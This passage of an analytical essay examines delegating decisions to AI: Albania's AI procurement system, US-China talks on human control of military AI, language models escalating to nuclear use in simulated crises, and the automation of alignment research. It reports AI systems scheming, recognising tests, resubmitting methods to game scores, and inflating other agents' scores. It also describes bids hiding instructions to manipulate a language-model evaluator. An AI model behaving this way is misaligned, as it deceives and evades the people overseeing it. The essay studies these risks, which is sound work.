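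24 Ore's *OCCRP* describes an alleged kidnapping. In August 2025, a few weeks before Rama's announcement, men in a car with a police siren seized the technology entrepreneur Gerond Meçe. One wore a uniform and claimed to represent SPAK. Meçe says they put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his company's complaints about more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. He agreed, and they let him go. Prosecutors suspect that the group that profited from the tenders organised the kidnapping.

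The investigation has since reached the intelligence service. On 26 August 2026, police arrested the businessman Ergys Agasi, who had been on the run for about eight months. Prosecutors accuse him of leading the group. Vlora Hyseni, then the head of the State Intelligence Service, was placed under house arrest in September on suspicion of disclosing classified information and helping Agasi while he was a fugitive. Tirana Times' *Albania’s Former Spy Chief Faces New Corruption and Money Laundering Investigation* reports that prosecutors are also looking into payments to companies linked to her brothers. No court has found that she received illicit money.

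This weakens the claim that a machine can remove tenders from the control of people who might rig them, because people at AKSHI write, host and update it. It does not prove that Diella is corrupt or that it would not work.

### Would a machine be more honest?

Rama's case for Diella is that technology "has no friends" and doesn't accept coffees or fear reprisals. This is true, and it matters in a country where men with a siren may come for someone who complains. Unlike an official with children, a program can't be frightened into choosing the wrong company. It can also read hundreds of pages of bids in minutes and apply the same rules to a stranger as to a minister's cousin. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* reports that Andi Hoxhaj, an anti-corruption expert at King's College London, thinks the idea is worth exploring if it helps to reduce corruption.

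Diella would not have protected Meçe, though, because he was a bidder and the kidnappers wanted him to drop his complaints. An evaluator that nobody can bribe or frighten can still only choose among the companies that remain in the competition, so it does little good if somebody frightens the honest ones into leaving.

Fixed rules also leave open who fixes them. Suppose two companies bid to build a school. Company A asks for 10 million euros and gets 70 points out of 100 for quality, while company B asks for 12 million and gets 95. The system gives each bid a total of

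w × 100 × (lowest price ÷ bid price) + (1 − w) × quality

where w is the weight on price. With w at 0.7, A gets 91 points and B about 87, so A wins. With w at 0.5, A gets 85 and B about 89, so B wins. The result changes at exactly 0.6. The program applies either weight with perfect consistency and takes no bribe, but anyone who can change w after seeing the bids decides who builds the school.

The government can prevent this trick by publishing the weights before companies bid, as procurement laws commonly require. Anyone trying to cheat would then have to target something else, such as the quality scores or the registers that feed the system. Automation increases the potential harm, because a bribed official can corrupt only the tenders he handles, while a false entry in a tax register could shut a company out of every tender in the country until someone corrects it. Companies might also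 hide instructions in their bids telling a language model to score them highly. When Rama announced the appointment, the government did not address the risk of manipulation.

Erjon Curraj, an expert on digital government, told OCCRP that even the most advanced system depends on the people who build it, supply its data and check its results. Jorida Tabaku, a Democratic Party member of parliament, worries that in a state without integrity AI will become a black box that centralises power. Both describe consequences of a system having no interests of its own. Rama presents this quality as a protection against bribery, but a system without interests also has no reason to resist anyone who changes its settings, including AKSHI.

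Critics underrate how consistency helps auditors. If the agency keeps the bids, the data and the exact version of the software, an auditor can rerun the evaluation and see whether the result is the same. An auditor can't do that with a private conversation between an official and a relative. But the records would have to be stored where AKSHI can't alter them, and the system would have to give the same answer to the same bids every time, which language models don't always do.

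Under the November model, part of the argument for incorruptible machines no longer applies. The time savings come mostly from clerical work, such as collecting certificates, so the government can save that time without delegating any decisions. Removing the opportunity for bribery would require removing the official, and the government has decided to keep him. The government could still gain a record of his reasons. If the software ranks company A first and the official chooses B, he has to explain why, and a prosecutor can read the explanation later. This would make corruption riskier for him, though still possible.

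### Who answers for a mistake

The AKSHI case shows why the opposition's question about whom to arrest matters. SPAK could put officials under house arrest because they had signed documents. In a report published two months after Diella became a minister, EU officials credited the prosecutors with positive results against high-level corruption. Nobody can prosecute Diella, and EFE notes that the government has never named anyone legally responsible for Diella's decisions. If an algorithm awarded a contract unlawfully, AKSHI could blame the data, the ministry could blame AKSHI, and both could blame a foreign supplier.

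Keeping decisions with officials answers this objection in principle. In practice, an official who approves whatever the software recommends may be punished for an error he could not have detected, while the people who configured the software go unpunished. The government would have to name someone responsible for the software's settings and data, in addition to the official who signs the contract.

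Citizens can't vote a system out of office either. This matters less for evaluating bids, since Albanians don't elect procurement officers and can vote against the prime minister who installed the software. It is a stronger objection to a machine that does a minister's job. A minister decides whether to spend money on a hospital or a motorway. People disagree about that because they want different things, and data on past tenders can't settle whose preference should win.

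A court can cancel a badly awarded contract, so procurement is a safer place than the armed forces to try delegating decisions to AI. Albania isn't yet bound by the EU's AI Act, and the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include procurement by name, so the Albanian government will have to decide many of the safeguards itself. It could start by testing the new system on the AKSHI tenders that prosecutors consider rigged and on some undisputed ones, then publishing which tenders the system flagged.

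## Human control of military decisions

Albania's government announced that a machine would make decisions, but its officials still make them. In military affairs, the danger is that machines will end up making decisions that governments have promised to leave to people, because the pace of war gives generals reasons to delegate more and more.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The latest promise is the understanding on military AI that Bessent announced after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. No written statement released after the talks included the understanding, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Bessent also left it unclear whether the two sides had agreed on any written mechanism, according to Fakti.bg's *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI*.

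In one interview, Bessent gave the agreement three different scopes. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that nobody should launch a major operation without a person being involved. Suppose a general orders an air campaign, and software then chooses and attacks 3,000 targets by itself. A rule about launching operations would allow this because a person launched the campaign, but a rule about any military decision would forbid it. A rule about major actions would forbid it only if a single air strike counts as major.

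"Involved" also sets a low standard, since it covers an officer who merely forwards a list of targets. Before the summit, Bessent had spoken of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", a higher standard.

China's published account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi called for keeping AI under human control. The reported call doesn't mention weapons.

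Xi had made a narrower but firmer commitment with Joe Biden in Lima in November 2024. The White House said the two presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". An official Chinese summary said the same, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The statement covered a single, easily recognised decision, it required human control rather than only human involvement, and both governments put it in writing. But it provided no way to check compliance, and AFP's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* reported in May 2026 that little further cooperation had followed.

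The promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons is also fairly easy to make, because few leaders want to give that decision away. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) report in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have made it in some form. They add that AI may still shape the assessments and options that reach the decision-maker. A president who has ten minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles still makes the decision, but he may have nothing to base it on except the software's output.

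### The argument from speed

Suppose a ship's radar picks up a missile 30 kilometres away, approaching at 900 metres a second. The crew has 33 seconds before it hits. An officer who needs 20 seconds to check the radar picture can deal with one missile, but if four arrive together, checking them in turn would take 80 seconds. A navy that requires a human decision for each missile could therefore lose the ship. People also make mistakes under such pressure. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people.

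The argument also applies to attack. If one army can find and strike a mobile missile launcher within two minutes and its enemy takes twenty, the enemy will often strike after the launcher has moved. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. American commanders who believe this will want to be faster still. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, Pete Hegseth, the head of the US defence department, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

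A government may also want less human control to make its threats more credible. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites research suggesting that a nuclear threat can be more credible when an automated system backs it, because the enemy can't hope that someone will lose their nerve. This reason would apply even when people have plenty of time to decide.

The advantage of speed lasts only until the other side catches up. If two armies both cut their decision time from twenty minutes to one, neither gains an advantage, and both lose nineteen minutes in which someone might have noticed a faulty radar. Many decisions don't need such speed. A country with missile submarines hidden at sea can retaliate the next day, so it doesn't have to decide within seconds whether a warning is real. The need for speed strongly supports automating a ship's defences but only weakly supports automating the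 decision to start a war. Most military decisions fall between these two, and a commander under pressure can nearly always find a reason to make them quickly.

### Delegation by small steps

An army can gradually hand its targeting over to software, as the bank in the earlier example could with its loans. At first, the software only sorts drone footage. Later, it suggests targets, and an officer must approve each one. If he gets 60 suggestions in an eight-hour shift, he has eight minutes for each. When the software improves and produces 960, he has thirty seconds, although the rule that a person must approve every strike hasn't changed. Because he rarely refuses, his superiors let him approve targets in groups, and eventually they let strikes go ahead unless he objects.

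Each of these permissions is only slightly broader than the one before, whose good record can be used to justify it. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) warned in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* that people who rely on AI advice may come to act on it "with minimal deliberation", which in effect leaves the machine in charge. Liao expects wartime commanders to do the same unless governments define which decisions people must make themselves.

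Officers' own skills matter too, because someone who has never chosen a target without the software will find it hard to tell when it is wrong. In June, Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, introduced two bills meant to protect such skills and to preserve human accountability and judgement in the US armed forces. According to Frudd, Congress has not passed either.

### What language models do in simulated crises

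How much this matters depends partly on what the machines would recommend. Researchers can't observe AI in real nuclear crises, so they simulate them.

Rivera and colleagues ran eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, with the same language model playing every country. Each day, each country chose among 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The team tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three scenarios. In a scenario that began without conflict, the average escalation score of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rose from about 10 to 26, and in some runs the score jumped by more than half in a single day. Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2 per cent of that model's actions. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 never ordered any. A version of GPT-4 without safety training, which once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason, ordered them in about 7 per cent of its actions.

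Those models are long out of date. Payne, who works at King's College London, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in a longer game between two nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21. Every turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an accident turned a chosen action into a more aggressive one, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

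In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. The models never picked any of the eight options for conceding, even when they were losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time. All-out nuclear war happened only three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because an accident escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2.

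GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when the game had a deadline. In games without a deadline, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every time to the other two models. When there was a deadline, it used them in every game and won three quarters of the time. Payne suspects that safety training gave the model a high threshold for escalation rather than a prohibition, though he can't prove this without knowing how OpenAI trained it. If he is right, a model that passes a test without time pressure may behave quite differently in an emergency, when commanders have the least time to check it.

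But the game's rules encouraged escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The number of deaths did not affect who won. A model that made a concession was therefore more or less choosing to lose. The rules don't fully explain the escalation, since GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns under them without going beyond nuclear posturing. But because the rules rewarded aggression, the 95 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often a model would advise a real government to use a nuclear weapon.

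Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (a think tank) and the company Scale AI, tested models without giving them an incentive to win. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and asked eight models to choose a course of action for a named country, with no score or later turns. In the 76 scenarios about escalating crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common, appearing in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

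These results are less far apart than 2 and 95 per cent suggest, because Jensen and colleagues counted answers and Payne counted games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two choices per turn, or 32 in all. If each choice independently carried a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one in a game would be

1 − 0.98^32 ≈ 0.48

A small risk in each decision adds up to a large one over a long crisis. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the scoring and from how each side reacted to the other. Length also mattered in *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026), which compared six models with people in four crisis simulations. The models' choices resembled people's at first but diverged in later rounds. However, those models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation, so aggression isn't inevitable.

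The models' inconsistency may be more of a problem for an officer than their aggression. Jensen and colleagues asked every model each question five times. In the escalation scenarios, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and for 24 per cent of the questions a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers but not in others. An officer who asks once will not know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice. The models also recommended nuclear threats or strikes more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 per cent), a difference that may partly reflect real differences in strategy.

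None of these experiments included the person who is supposed to stay in control. They can show that a model is capable of giving reckless advice, or that its restraint depends on the situation, but not how often an officer would follow that advice or how a military system with its own instructions and data would behave. Researchers would have to test officers and software together to find that out, including in cases where the software is wrong.

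### Approval without judgement

The US defence department's main rule on the subject is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. It doesn't ban these weapons, but it requires that their design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

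The US government has explained that the appropriate level of human judgement varies with the weapon and the situation, and that such judgement need not mean manual control. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces use them. Human-supervised systems that defend ships and bases against fast attacks are exempt from this review, for the reason illustrated by the four-missile example.

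Under the directive, a commander can exercise judgement before the attack by choosing where and for how long to activate a weapon. A commander who knows that an area of desert contains only enemy tanks may judge better beforehand than an officer who must approve a strike every thirty seconds. But this judgement depends on the commander's knowledge of the area, and a column of refugees may enter it after the weapon is activated.

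An officer can also approve every strike without judging any of them. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 vehicles in a region are missile launchers, and that software correctly labels 94 per cent of launchers and 94 per cent of everything else. It will flag 94 launchers and 594 other vehicles, so only 14 per cent of the flagged vehicles are launchers. An officer who sees a flagged vehicle on his screen, with a note that the software is 94 per cent accurate, may think it is almost certainly a launcher. To notice the mistake, he needs information that didn't come from the software and enough time to use it. He also needs a superior who won't blame him for refusing a strike.

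### Anthropic's dispute with the defence department

In February 2026, the US defence department and Anthropic disputed who sets these limits. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was using Anthropic's Claude on classified networks and wanted to be able to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

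Amodei set out the company's position in a public statement on 26 February. He said today's frontier models are not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and offered to work with the department on making the models more reliable. He didn't object to such weapons in principle, and accepted that they might prove critical to national defence. The department replied that it did not want to use AI for weapons without human involvement, but that a company could not dictate how the armed forces used a lawful tool. The next day, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

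The department was right that a commander can't have a supplier deciding in the middle of a war which operations it approves of. But "any lawful purpose" restricts autonomous weapons very little, because the main rule on them is a directive that permits them after review and that the department can rewrite without asking Congress. If the department didn't intend to use Claude in autonomous weapons, an exception for them would barely have limited its plans.

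OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within days and published part of the wording. The contract bars the department from using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Unlike Anthropic's exception, this limit depends on the government's own rules, so it weakens if the department relaxes its policy. OpenAI also said it would provide its models only through the cloud, which makes them harder to build into a weapon. That is a stronger safeguard, but it doesn't prevent an officer from approving whatever a model recommends.

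### What a verifiable rule would need

The United States and China would find a promise of human control harder to check than a limit on chips. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but a command post looks the same whether its officers weigh each strike or approve everything. Either country can also change its software from one arrangement to the other overnight.

The two governments would first have to list the decisions that only people may make. The list would include using nuclear weapons, and probably also a first attack on another state's forces and any attack on its early-warning systems. It would not include shooting down an incoming missile, because no one could keep a promise to leave that decision to people. The list would settle what counts as "major", which Bessent's account leaves open. Liao wants governments to work through concrete scenarios in which AI errors start or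 widen a war, which would also be a good way to decide what belongs on the list.

The rule would also need a minimum time for review. If each reserved decision requires ten minutes of one officer's attention, an officer can make at most 48 in an eight-hour shift, and 960 decisions in a shift require 20 officers. Inspectors could compare that number with the size of the staff, which is more precise than asking whether officers exercised judgement. A minimum time also makes an army slower, and neither side would accept it for decisions in which a few minutes determine who survives, so the list of reserved decisions has to be short if the rule is to last.

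Finally, the commanders would have to keep records of what the software recommended, what else the officer saw, how long he took and what he decided. Neither country would show the other these records in peacetime, but it could send a digital fingerprint of each entry, a short code computed from the text that would no longer match if anyone changed the text. After an incident, it could disclose the relevant entries, perhaps through the channel the two governments agreed to set up in September, and the other side could check them against the codes. This would help with accidents like those in Payne's games, where the opponent saw an escalation and couldn't know that it was unintended.

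Fingerprints prove that nobody changed an entry afterwards, but not that the entry was true or that the officer was thinking. Exercises could better test whether officers are thinking. Airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to check that screeners are paying attention. An army could likewise add false targets to the software's recommendations and count how many its officers reject. If they approve nearly all of them, the army has in practice delegated the decision to the software, even if its rules require an officer to make it.

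## Handing AI research over to AI

AI companies, like armies, are under pressure from faster rivals, and they have delegated more of their own work to AI than any army has. AI systems now write code, run experiments and help to train their successors. Mistakes they make in this work can end up in the next system.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so outsiders have to rely largely on what AI companies publish about themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its software in May 2026. The amount of code is a poor measure of research, because someone can spend a week thinking about an experiment that takes an hour to program. People also have to check the code Claude writes,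 and this checking has become the bottleneck.

Suppose writing code takes half of a research project's time, and choosing experiments, checking the code and interpreting the results take the other half. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its former time, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the project's speed. To go faster than that, a company has to speed up the other half too, and the obvious way is to delegate that work to AI, including checking the code.

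In September, Anthropic published a broader measure, reporting that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The figure counts work that Claude leads under human supervision. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the figure would be too high if they overrated Claude's contribution. A quarter of the work could also produce much more or much less than a quarter of the progress.

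Anthropic has also examined how well Claude chooses the next step in research. In 129 cases where people had taken a detour, Claude's proposed next step was better than the person's 64 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder. The sample included only cases where people had gone wrong, so it doesn't show that Claude chooses better in general.

In 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted an AI research intern by September 2026 and a more advanced AI researcher by March 2028, The Information reported. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company has met its first target by its own measurements. The company defines an intern as a system that can do clearly specified research under human direction, including work that would take a skilled researcher several days. The 2028 system would set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

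OpenAI's research staff also use 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every day of human work. At eight hours per workday, that is about 25 hours of running time, or slightly more than one agent working around the clock for each person. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

The agents still need a lot of help. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI has delegated much of the labour, but its staff still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a model.

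### The argument for delegating safety research

Joe Carlsmith argues in his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that the companies should try very hard to delegate alignment research too. Carlsmith, a philosopher who has since joined Anthropic, worries about a future in which AI systems work on making AI more capable while people work on making it safe. People are slow, and few know how to do alignment research. If they need two years to solve a problem and the dangerous model arrives in six months, their solution comes too late. A long pause would give them time, but Carlsmith doubts that governments and companies will manage one.

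His goal is a system that can safely do every kind of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He calls it an "alignment MVP", after the minimum viable product that a start-up builds first. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, which could do the same research. So if people could solve the whole alignment problem alone, they could also build the MVP first and get its help. They might be able to build it even if they couldn't solve the whole problem alone.

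This shows that solving alignment with AI's help is at least as feasible as solving it without, but not that anyone will do it safely. MIRI's researchers think that a system capable enough to solve alignment is already dangerous. Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because the system he has in mind only has to match the best human researchers, which is well short of superintelligence.

People could let an alignment MVP do research without waiting for approval and still supervise it, reading the results as they came out and stepping in when they found a problem. Carlsmith distinguishes this from "hand-off", in which people no longer play a meaningful part in making the research safe or good.

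In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, considers what he calls full deference, in which AI systems would do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, manage other serious risks and make the strategic decisions. He expects that developers who refuse to defer will become uncompetitive, and that people will at some point be unable to control highly capable systems anyway. If developers have no time to do better, he thinks deferring is probably the best strategy left. But he thinks rushing it would be hugely risky, and he would much rather buy time.

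Greenblatt wants the systems to accept correction and shutdown, and to leave long-term questions, such as how to govern the Earth, to people. But under full deference, people would have no reliable protection if a system turned out to have different goals, and they would regain their authority only if the system returned it. Full deference is therefore a form of handover, even though it is meant to keep people in charge in the long run.

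His main hope is that a good enough first system would make its successors better aligned and wiser than itself, so the first one wouldn't have to be perfect. He guesses that with a good start and perhaps a month's lead over outside dangers, the systems would have a better than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks. He is fairly confident that something like this self-improvement is possible, but admits that nobody knows how easy it is to start.

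### Conditions and tests

Carlsmith names three hurdles: people must be able to evaluate the research, the systems must not sabotage it, and somebody must provide enough time and resources. Greenblatt goes into more detail about what the systems themselves would have to be like. Together, their conditions are roughly these:

| Condition | A possible test | How the test could mislead |
|---|---|---|
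| The system isn't scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal of its own | Give it easy chances to cheat or gain power, and inspect its internal reasoning | It may recognise the test and behave |
| It has sound judgement on questions that are hard to check | Let it work in a field where experts know the answers, or on research that nobody has published | Good judgement in physics may not carry over to alignment |
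| It stays open to correction | See whether it follows its written rules, including those on shutdown, in very unfamiliar situations | It may behave differently when more is at stake |
| It stays reliable during long projects | Run a trial a fifth as long as the real project | The trial has to leave out the most dangerous tasks |
| It is only just capable enough for the job | Compare it with top experts in exams and trial work | Nobody knows exactly which abilities the job requires |
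| The developer provides enough time, staff and computing power | Have an outside auditor check budgets and schedules | The developer may cut both when a rival gets ahead |

Greenblatt wants the system to be only just capable enough because a cleverer one, though better at research, would be harder to oversee and more likely to be scheming. A system at the level of top experts would already work many times faster than they do, so developers would gain little by waiting for a better one.

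The condition about judgement is the hardest to test. Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. In some fields, they only have to see whether a number went up. In ordinary science, they can use experiments and mathematics to tell good ideas from bad ones fairly well. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people mostly have to think about whether an argument is right, and they often disagree. Alignment includes all three. Carlsmith wants to automate the experimental part first, then use the automated research to find better ways of checking the rest.

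When people can't judge a piece of work directly, they can still learn something about it from how its author usually behaves. A manager may be able to catch an employee's innocent programming mistakes but not the ones he hides on purpose, so she also needs to know whether he is likely to hide any. With AI, researchers can study how behaviour carries over from easy problems to hard ones. They might train a system on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones, to predict how it will do on problems too hard for them to mark. This works only if the system isn't manipulating the results.

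Long trials are feasible because AI works fast. Suppose a developer plans to let its systems work unsupervised for five months, and they work 50 times as fast as people. A one-month trial would then cover about four years of human work. But somebody has to judge the results, and Greenblatt points out that people need nearly as long to check some projects as to do them. He expects the testing to be a mess if developers have only a few months for it.

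### What automated researchers have achieved

The best evidence for automation comes from problems where progress can be measured by a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten known faults of language models, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth). Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, and the agents ran on its Claude Opus 4.8.

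For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small model. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip and received a score. It shared the result with the other agents and tried again. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the remaining gap that the method closed:

(new result − old result) ÷ (1 − old result)

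A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8 had closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. If a method closed 90 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 10 per cent on another, the geometric mean would be √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, compared with an ordinary average of 0.5. A method that made no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall, so an agent couldn't score well by improving on one and ignoring the others.

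For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues applied a leading method for each fault to larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the original, and the gains held. They also compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On all seven faults with human proposals, the agents beat the best proposal after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150.

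This comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could see their scores and try again, while the people got one attempt. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150, and some of those scores were bound to be high by luck. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results, which is more telling than the comparison. Once people had chosen the benchmarks, the agents didn't seem to need further direction.

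In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained a stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Carlsmith's and Greenblatt's plans both rely on one system aligning a more capable one. After about 60 hours, Sonnet had raised the model's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet had selected its method using the same kind of audit that produced the 65 per cent score. The audit covered only the ten faults, so a fault that nobody had thought to measure would not have affected the score.

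In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked agents to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers, without a score to optimize. The agents had six days, $3,000 of AI use and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would for a leading conference and rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

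The agents did all the engineering without help, but their judgement was poor. They tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with over half of their AI budget unspent. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and in dozens of rounds the reviewers never recommended acceptance. The reviewers found many of the faults that the human authors later identified. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats, when they should have redesigned the study.

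Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had done the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on one paper with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but newer models may do better.

The agents that failed here ran on Opus 4.8, the same model that beat the human researchers in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The difference lay mostly in the task. The model did well when people had already decided what counted as success, and badly when it had to decide for itself what would count as a good answer. A company that wants to know whether its next model is safe also has to decide what would count as a good answer.

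### When worker and checker share a flaw

Four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute argued in 2026 that automated research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment of the next model, even if the AI systems doing the research weren't scheming (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*).

Training rewards AI systems for work that people approve of. If reviewers catch most errors of one kind, the system learns to avoid them, and the errors that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss. AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't expect. For example, an agent setting up a test of a model might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested.

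Another AI could check the work, but two copies of a model share their weights and training data, so they are likely to miss the same errors. Suppose 10 per cent of an AI system's safety studies contain a serious error, and a checker misses one error in ten. If the checker's mistakes are independent of the worker's, only 1 per cent of the studies would pass with a serious error. A second independent checker would cut this to 0.1 per cent.

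Now suppose that half of the errors fall in a blind spot that the worker and the checker share. The checker misses all of those and a tenth of the others, so the share of studies that get through with an error is

10% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 5.5%

A second checker with the same blind spot would only reduce this to about 5 per cent, and a thousand more would hardly lower it further. The developer might still feel very safe after seeing a thousand approvals.

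In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Opus 4.8 both did the research and monitored it for cheating. The monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent, mostly because an agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. If there is another kind of cheating that Opus 4.8 can't recognise, it isn't counted in the 2.4 per cent. The hidden benchmark was a partial remedy, because the computer's operating system kept the data away from the agents whether or not the monitors noticed any cheating.

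An AI checker might also be too lenient. Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* summarises a finding that some recent models seem inclined to raise other agents' scores as well as their own. Using a rival company's model as the checker should help, though models trained on much of the same text may still share some blind spots.

In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on this, because a developer that trusts a mistaken assessment may release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. That model may then help to assess its own successor. Suppose each generation has a 2 per cent chance of passing on a serious flaw that nobody notices. Over ten generations, the total risk is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 per cent. If every generation halves the risk for the next, as Greenblatt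 hopes, the total stays near 4 per cent. If the risk doubles each time because the systems get harder to understand, the total passes 50 per cent after five generations.

Nobody knows which of these is closest to the truth. Carlsmith finds some comfort in the fact that companies also need reliable AI research for commercial reasons, so they will work on ways to check it. But he thinks this incentive has limits, because a failed attempt to make a model more capable usually wastes only money and time. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adds that companies can measure capability by revenue, whereas alignment ultimately depends on people's fallible judgement. If so, research that makes AI more powerful may always be easier to automate than research that makes it safe.

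### Anthropic's constitution and Wang's objection

Anthropic writes in its constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, that it expects to let them do more by themselves as it becomes more confident in their values and behaviour. It considers granting AI irrevocable power a much bigger step and warns against doing so.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a November 2026 essay that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," according to TheWrap. He finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, or of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He also criticises others in the industry who treat superintelligence as inevitable and think the only question is how to build it safely.

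The two positions are closer than they sound, because both oppose giving AI power that people can't take back, and Wang also expects AI to automate AI research. The constitution leaves open how far delegation might go if trust keeps growing, while Wang wants the industry to choose a future in which people have more agency. He says companies will probably have to leave their "default path" to do this, but The Free Press Journal notes that he doesn't say whether Meta is on that path. The most concrete proposal he mentions is Mark Zuckerberg's, that AI companies should devote the vast majority of their computing power to serving customers rather than to recursive self-improvement.

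Wang's main evidence that AI has changed is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. A mathematician announced the proof on 20 November after working with Claude. It has passed several computer checks, and independent mathematicians reportedly consider it almost certainly valid. The proof is impressive evidence of AI's ability, but weaker evidence that people can safely delegate alignment research to it. A computer can check a proof line by line, even if no person understands how the AI found it, but it can't check in the same way whether a new model will behave well once it is in use.

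Anthropic's approach has a related difficulty. Trust should grow with evidence, but as AI does more of the safety research, it will also produce more of the evidence. A company could come to trust its models more because of reports the models wrote. To avoid this, it would need some evidence gathered without them, such as hidden tests designed by people or inspections by outsiders.

### Which steps people can reverse

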